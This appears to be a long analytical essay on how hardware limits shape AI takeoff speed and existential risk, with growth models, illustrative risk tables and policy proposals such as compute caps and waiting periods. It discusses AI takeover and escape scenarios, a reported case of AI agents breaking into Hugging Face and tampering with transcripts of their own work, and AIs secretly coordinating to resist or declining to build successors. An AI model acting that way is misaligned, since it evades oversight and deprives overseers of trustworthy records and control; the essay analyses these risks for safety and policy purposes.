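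The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of about 75-fold a year. After two years, the price falls less than fivefold a year. An ability that needs a large cluster today could therefore become much cheaper within its first year.

But a price doesn't directly measure how many chips an AI needs, because competition, better hardware and better software can all lower it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that these causes together lower prices 5- to 10-fold a year. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for some of the drop. Only software gains help an AI on a fixed set of chips, and one of the estimates Tadepalli uses puts those at 3.2-fold a year. The table applies both rates to an AI that needs 1,000 chips when it first appears.

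| Years later | Chips needed if the requirement falls 13-fold a year | Chips needed if it falls 3.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 313 |
| 2 | 6 | 98 |
| 3 | fewer than 1 | 31 |

At the slower rate, the AI would need about six years to fit on one chip. It might never get there, because its parameters also have to fit into the chip's memory. The models that reach the same score more cheaply are usually new, smaller ones, which may lack abilities the test doesn't cover. Another reader pointed out that finishing open-ended work takes retries and human checks, which may not be getting cheaper nearly as fast.

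Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. If that gap persists, people who want to keep a dangerous ability off small machines have about a year to prepare after it first appears in a data centre.

### Dependence, visibility and slow machines

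There are good reasons to think hardware would hold back even a very capable AI. In *Why Recursive Self-Improvement Might Not Be the Existential Risk We Fear*, Arifette and Dabert, two master's students, list limits on computing and energy, the slow pace of hardware development, and oversight by governments and markets. Their claim that AI can't creatively redesign its own code is out of date, but the physical limits don't depend on it. Markets are a poor example of a limit, since investors and customers are paying for the rapid growth in AI companies' compute.

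The best reassurance is that AI depends on people to run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips. An AI that killed everyone today would stop working when the electricity failed, so one that planned ahead and aimed to keep running would have a strong reason not to kill everyone.

An AI's need for some people to keep the power on gives no protection if the AI doesn't care whether it survives, or if a person uses it as a weapon. This need also protects people's lives better than their freedom, because the people the AI relies on don't have to be in charge or even know whom they are working for. If such an arrangement became permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody were killed.

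An AI's dependence on people may not last. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers what would happen if robots could do most manual work. Demand for them would be nearly unlimited, because billions of people do physical jobs. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to build the robots an AI would need to do without people, regardless of the AI's goals.

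A second reason for reassurance is that large data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide. If an AI were growing out of control in one, people would know where to cut the power. Outsiders can even estimate a data centre's computing capacity. Epoch AI put Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

Anyone trying to stop such an AI would first have to know that something was wrong. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are running customers' requests or something their owner never approved. Chan and colleagues write that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee. They suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads, which would be more practical than switching off a whole site that thousands of customers rely on.

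Smaller sites are also much easier to miss. The 1,700 chips in the earlier example would use less than a fiftieth as much power as a data centre with 100,000. The authorities evidently can't keep track of every chip, either. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, which would be about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. People organised that trade, and an AI would probably need human partners to do the same.

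A third reason is that physical action is slow. Robots have to be built in factories, whereas software can copy itself in seconds. Chan and colleagues accept that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because running experiments and setting up supplies of specialised materials take time. If an AI had to build an army before it could do any harm, people would have years of warning.

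Slowness protects people only if the attack needs more physical work than the defence. With self-spreading threats, the defence needs more work, because the attacker acts once and the defenders have to reach everyone. An AI could also use existing factories, vehicles and weapons by hacking their controls or persuading the people who operate them. The warning time helps only if people recognise the threat and agree to act on it.

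### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that an AI that no longer depended on people would threaten humanity in the long run, even if it had no hostile intentions. They call their argument substrate-needs convergence because it starts from the physical needs of the hardware. In their argument, the danger comes from natural selection among the AI's parts, whatever the AI's goals, whereas the more familiar worry is that an AI with almost any goal would seek power as a means to it.

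Machines wear out, so an AI that managed without people would have to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make its replacements. Its parts and programs would vary a little. Those that happened to change their surroundings in ways that led to more like themselves would become more common, and the planet would gradually come to suit machines. People need conditions close to room temperature, but hardware tolerates a much wider range, and making it takes extreme heat. Landry and Ellen conclude that the environment would eventually become deadly to people. Landry expects this to take less than 500 years.

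The main objection is that deliberate design works much faster than natural selection. An AI could have its copies check one another's code and delete any that had changed, which would leave very little variation for selection to act on. If it cared about people, it could also move its factories to places where nobody lived, or off the planet.

Landry and Ellen reply that such checks work for simple errors, like a single wrong digit in a file, but not for all the ways a worldwide industry affects its surroundings. Worse, the checks would remove only the harmful variants they could detect, so the others would spread.

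This argument has some merit, since human industry has often caused pollution for decades before anyone noticed. But for everyone to die, the harmful effects would have to grow uncorrected for generations, and by then people would be falling ill, which would make the effects visible. An AI that cared about people would notice this and look for the cause, while one that didn't care would be dangerous for simpler reasons, probably long before selection among its parts had much effect.

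## How hardware limits change the size of existential risk

Hardware limits affect existential risk in two ways. They help determine how AI progress unfolds, and they change how dangerous each course of events would be. We can separate the two effects by dividing the future into three growth regimes. In a software explosion, progress accelerates on existing chips. In hardware-bound growth, it continues only as fast as industry can make more or better chips. In an early plateau, it levels off before AI can do most human work, however many chips there are. The total risk is then

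P(C) = P(S) · P(C | S) + P(H) · P(C | H) + P(L) · P(C | L)

Here C is an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and S, H and L are the software explosion, hardware-bound growth and the early plateau. P(C | S) is the chance of a catastrophe if there is a software explosion. The chances of the three regimes add up to 1.

### An example with illustrative numbers

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates.

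| Growth regime | Chance of the regime | Chance of catastrophe within it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software explosion | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Hardware-bound growth | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| Early plateau | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.9% |

We can change one input at a time to see which matters most. When we change the chance of a software explosion, we split the remaining probability between the other two regimes in the same ratio as before.

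| Input | Range | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in a software explosion | 5% to 75% | 6.9% to 27.9% |
| Chance of catastrophe in hardware-bound growth | 2% to 30% | 8.9% to 22.9% |
| Chance of a software explosion | 10% to 50% | 9.4% to 16.4% |
| Chance of catastrophe in an early plateau | 0.5% to 10% | 12.6% to 14.5% |

The 10 to 50 per cent range covers Davidson's and Forethought's estimates for a software explosion, though the two define it differently. The 75 per cent figure comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which models cases where full-speed development has a 25 or a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The other ranges are guesses.

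The total risk depends most on how dangerous a software explosion would be, mainly because people disagree about that so much. Even knowing for certain which regime we are in would change the total less. With these numbers, the total is 7.7 per cent if a software explosion is impossible and 25 per cent if it is inevitable. If all three regimes were equally dangerous, the total would be the same in each.

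The formula separates the regimes too sharply. A burst of software progress might fade after a 30-fold improvement, leaving further growth limited by hardware, but the burst could still be as dangerous as the start of an intelligence explosion. A plateau isn't necessarily safe, since AI might reach a dangerous level of capability before progress stalls.

### Less warning and a wider lead

Faster growth leaves people less time to respond. If a government takes a year to pass a law, AI advances by one year's worth of progress at today's pace in that time, or by ten years' worth if progress is ten times as fast. Ord adds that each new model would then be a bigger jump from the last, so society might never get to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

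Faster improvement also widens the gap between the leader and its rivals. Suppose two companies follow the 17-month example from the growth models, but one starts six months after the other. At today's pace, a six-month lead makes the leader's software about 2.5 times as good as its rival's. A year after the leader automates its research, its software is 5 times as good, and after 18 months it is about 150 times as good. If better software speeds up research only when a new model arrives every three months, the leader's software is less than 4 times as good after 18 months. Long training runs, which a shortage of chips makes more likely, would therefore keep rivals closer together.

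A wide gap is dangerous even if the leader's AI does exactly what its owners want. Chan and colleagues point out that courts, legislatures, rival companies and other countries can restrain a powerful group only if the group can't vastly outthink them. A state with a modest military lead might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. But the lead would shrink if rivals could steal or copy the leader's software.

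### One flawed system and its successors

When AI builds AI, a system with harmful goals could deliberately pass them on to every later system. People would have to discover those goals before the system's successors replaced it. If the goals take six months to detect and a new generation arrives every month, they could spread through six generations before anyone notices. If generations were a year apart, people would have time to find them in the first one.

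Finding flaws may also get harder. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise to recognise a problem and the opportunity to fix it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with transcripts of their own work, which are among the records an investigator would rely on.

### Defences that need physical work

In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, but defending against an engineered disease requires making and distributing a vaccine. If that takes a year while AI research runs ten times as fast as today, attackers gain ten years' worth of new methods in the meantime.

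Making weapons takes physical work too, so much of the risk depends on how far AI speeds up work outside computers. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that differing expectations about this speedup explain most of the disagreement about AI risk. She thinks many people who expect human-level AI soon but aren't worried about extinction expect it to change the physical world slowly. To compare views, she proposes estimating how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each year if AI took over all the thinking in them.

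Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simple model to argue that physical tests would hold back even a superintelligence. An agent chooses which idea to test next. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool where a fraction r of the ideas are useful. Its chance of picking a useful idea is

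π = β + (1 − β) · r

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligence. If a tenth of the ideas are useful, the ordinary researcher picks a useful one 19 per cent of the time and the superintelligence 91 per cent, which makes the superintelligence about 4.8 times as fast. It can't be more than 9 times as fast, however rare useful ideas are. In Luuk's simulations, making each test take 100 times as long made even a researcher who always picks useful ideas about 95 times slower.

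The limit of 9 is the ratio of the two values Luuk chose for β. A real superintelligence might also think of ideas that weren't in the pool, or design one test that settled several questions. The point about testing time is more convincing. Software tests take minutes or days, while testing a new material or drug can take months, which explains why software could advance much faster than other technology during a software explosion. The danger from a sudden explosion therefore depends heavily on how much harm AI can do with computers, existing equipment and existing knowledge.

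### How slow growth could end badly

Slower growth gives more time for safety research, but it also gives more people time to obtain dangerous AI. Suppose each organisation that has it runs a 0.1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe each year. If one company alone has it for two years, the total risk is 0.2 per cent. If twenty organisations have it for ten years, and the risks are independent, the total is 18 per cent. These numbers are illustrative too, and defences might improve over the ten years.

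People could also hand over control gradually. A company might let AI choose its suppliers, then set its budget, then hire its managers, because each step saves money and competitors are doing the same. Each decision might be reversible at first, but after twenty years nobody may remember how to do the work. Governments face a similar danger. A leader who tries to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and Chan and colleagues warn that automating their work could remove that need. Expensive chips would slow this process by keeping AI labour expensive, but wouldn't change the incentives behind it.

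A pause in software research could build up a hardware overhang if chip production continued. The world's stock of AI compute has been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate it would grow about 11-fold during a two-year pause. When research resumed, a developer with the same share of the world's compute could immediately start a training run 11 times as large as before the pause, an increase that has recently taken about a year and a half. It could also run 11 times as many automated researchers. Progress would be more sudden than it would have been without the pause.

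The overhang would be smaller if the pause reduced demand for chips, since companies buy many of them because they expect better models. A pause that also limited chip production would avoid most of the problem, but it would leave customers with fewer chips to run existing AI, making it harder to win support for the pause.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Much of his case concerns diminishing returns. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but computers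 haven't become 33 million times more intelligent.

This is a good argument against assuming that a million-fold gain in efficiency makes AI a million times more intelligent. It is a weaker argument against acceleration, because the doublings can speed up. If each doubling of software quality adds the same amount of ability, then ability still accelerates in the 17-month example, where nine doublings take 17 months instead of 40. A linear gain can also matter a great deal. In chess, every 400 points added to a player's rating lead multiplies their odds by ten.

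Chalmers argued that small differences between designers can make a large difference to what they design, using Alan Turing and an average person as an example. But one exceptional designer isn't enough to show that each generation of AI could improve the next by a constant proportion. The estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are more direct evidence, but they are too close to 1 to settle the question.

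*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, argues that a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis is easier to defend than the strong one and nearly as worrying. That seems right, because an AI doesn't have to be a thousand times more intelligent than people to outwit them. In the example, if Thorstad's doubts lowered the chance of a software explosion from 30 to 10 per cent, the total risk would fall only from 12.9 to 9.4 per cent.

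### AIs that decline to build their successors

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib accepts that AI might be able to improve itself but argues that it probably wouldn't want to. He reasons that a more capable successor with different goals would threaten its creator just as it would threaten people. Training the successor on the creator's own objective wouldn't solve the problem, because the two could still end up with different goals. An AI trained to make paper clips might have come to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same objective, might come to value casting it.

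Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and controlling its successor's goals. An AI that recognises the danger first should wait until it can control its successor's goals. One that can improve itself first might start, then stop once it understood the risk. One that learns to control its successor's goals first has no reason to stop. Salib thinks AI will most likely recognise the danger first and learn to control its successor's goals last. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that AIs could resist competitive pressure better than people can, by cooperating.

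Critics reply that AI can improve in ways that pose little risk to its goals. It can run the same model more efficiently, use better tools, or make temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib answers that copies might compete with the original, because an AI trained on its own results may care only about what it achieves itself. He considers faster hardware fairly safe for the AI, but expects people to notice if it tries to build a chip factory.

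An AI with a fixed stock of chips can still improve by running the same model more efficiently, but those gains run out. If it is as cautious as Salib expects, it might therefore improve for a while and then wait for new chips.

In practice, companies, not AIs, currently decide whether to build successors. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so today's systems evidently help build them. A company could retrain an AI that openly refused. If AIs secretly coordinated to resist, progress might slow, but people would already have lost control of an important part of AI research.

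### Institutions that change slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society, but argue that the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. A hospital, for example, can't use a better diagnostic system until it has tested the system, trained its staff and decided who is responsible for mistakes. The idea goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

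Unlike Thorstad's argument, this one mainly lowers the chance of catastrophe within each regime. Even after a software explosion, AI might have to wait for organisations to give it power over anything important. Kapoor and colleagues don't dismiss recursive self-improvement, but want better evidence about it. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

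Slow institutions protect against harm that needs their approval, but they don't slow a criminal or an AI that breaks into a network. Slow institutions also delay defences. Chan and colleagues note that legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up. AI companies adopt new AI very quickly, so research could accelerate long before most other organisations change.

### Forecasts that assume more chips

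In November, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. The term means that a company would rather rely entirely on such AIs than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

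The group's main evidence is METR's report on Anthropic, which it takes to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The figure would be nearer 1.4 if growth in research compute contributed as much as Tadepalli argues. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group then kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and got a median date of February 2027. But less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual part of the model's output, and the group isn't sure why the model was wrong.

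These forecasts assume that the stock of chips keeps growing. According to ronbodkin (2026) in *AI Takeoff*, the group's model assumes compute will grow about 2.8-fold a year, whatever happens to AI progress. At that rate compute roughly doubles in eight months, so even a forecast for the middle of 2027 assumes about twice as much compute as in November 2026. If chip deliveries stopped, we should expect later dates, but the published forecasts don't include an estimate of how much later.

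The dates also depend on how quickly AI learns to judge research. ronbodkin built a variant where AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a good test score reflects something of real value. This moves the date when AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, with the same growth in compute.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he wants a pause.

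In late November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next large model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low largely because researchers keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the delayed run can use them. If compute grows 2.8-fold a year, the company also has about 13 per cent more of it after the delay and can make the run larger.

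### If growth needs more chips

If AI growth depends on hardware, governments could slow it by limiting how many chips companies make, buy or connect to power. Such limits would be easier to check than limits on ideas, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. The limits would also prevent a hardware overhang.

Better software would weaken hardware limits. One of the estimates Tadepalli uses implies that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3.2-fold a year. If that continued, a fixed stock of chips could do about ten times as much after two years as it can today. If hardware constrains growth, the gains from software should eventually slow, but a limit might have to hold for years before that happened. Limits on new chips would also leave companies with the chips they already have.

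Unlike other hardware limits, export controls slow some developers more than others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep them while the United States seeks an agreement with China on AI safety. If access to chips determines how fast AI improves, export controls could give the leading country time to slow down safely. They could also widen its lead and increase the danger that it would use AI to dominate others.

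### If better software is enough

If existing chips are enough for an intelligence explosion, governments would have to limit how companies use them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company publish audited figures for how it divides its compute and use no more than 15 per cent of it for research that makes AI more capable, compared with 64 per cent in their example. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosion by a year.

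Going from 64 to 15 per cent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. In the standard growth equation, fewer chips slow a fully automated explosion but don't prevent it. It would take 4.3 times as long if λ is 1, and about twice as long if λ is 0.5. The cap would work better as AI replaced human researchers, because the AI researchers would run on the same limited compute.

It is hard to decide which research to restrict. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and they admit there are many borderline cases. A strict rule would restrict some useful safety research, but companies could get around a loose one by relabeling ordinary research as safety work. Auditors would also have to find any chips that a company hadn't declared.

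Larsen and Dean would move compute from research to customers and safety work. Gan considers taking compute for safety research from customers instead. In Gan's model, doing this early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in the pessimistic case and from 25 to 14 per cent in the milder one. Cutting capability research as well would improve these results by at most one percentage point. In the earlier example, lowering the risk within a software explosion from 25 to 14 per cent reduces the total risk to 9.6 per cent, which is about the same reduction as making the explosion a third as likely. But Gan's results depend on assumptions about how quickly extra compute makes AI safer, which nobody has measured.

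Reporting duties are easier to introduce because they don't require anyone to slow down. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve and how they supervise the AI they use internally. They also suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies, as the United States does at nuclear power stations. Existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use only internally or don't specify what companies must measure.

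Reports help only if someone can act on them in time. If progress is ten times as fast as today, a three-month-old report misses as much progress as a report two and a half years old does now. Governments would therefore need to agree in advance on what would trigger a response. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse its new powers by slowing every company except one it favoured.

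### Waiting before a model does research

A more direct approach is to slow the self-improvement loop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company can use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

In Ord's terms, a waiting period lengthens the generation time. In the earlier example, a new model is ready every three months. If the researchers can't use each model until three months after it is ready, software improves about 7-fold in 18 months instead of 18-fold. It reaches the 18-fold level after about 24 months, six months later than it would without the wait.

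Forecasters using the AI Futures Project's models got broadly similar results. The first two columns of delays are Lifland's, and the last is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can replace the best AI researchers | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
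| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two later milestones are delayed by more than a single wait because the wait applies to each new model. All the delays are still short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if superintelligence were six models away, the waits would total only 12 weeks. A longer wait would cause longer delays but also give companies more reason to split a large advance into small ones that didn't count as "much more capable".

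### How much time rivals allow

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He still thinks a complete pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

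Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

Whether AI growth needs more chips affects how much time a country can gain by slowing down. If it does, a rival with few chips can't easily overtake, and other countries can check compliance with an agreement partly by counting chips. If software is enough, a rival might catch up by stealing the leader's methods or discovering them itself. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have worse models to learn from and worse algorithms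 to steal. This helps only while China depends on American advances. In a software explosion, protecting those algorithms from theft could matter more than controlling chips.

### If progress levels off early

In an early plateau, limits on AI research would do little to improve safety and might delay useful products. Most of the remaining danger would come from people misusing existing AI, and from governments and companies giving AI more control than they could take back. Better computer security, faster vaccine production and people who can still do essential work without AI would all help, as they would in a software explosion if they were ready before it began.
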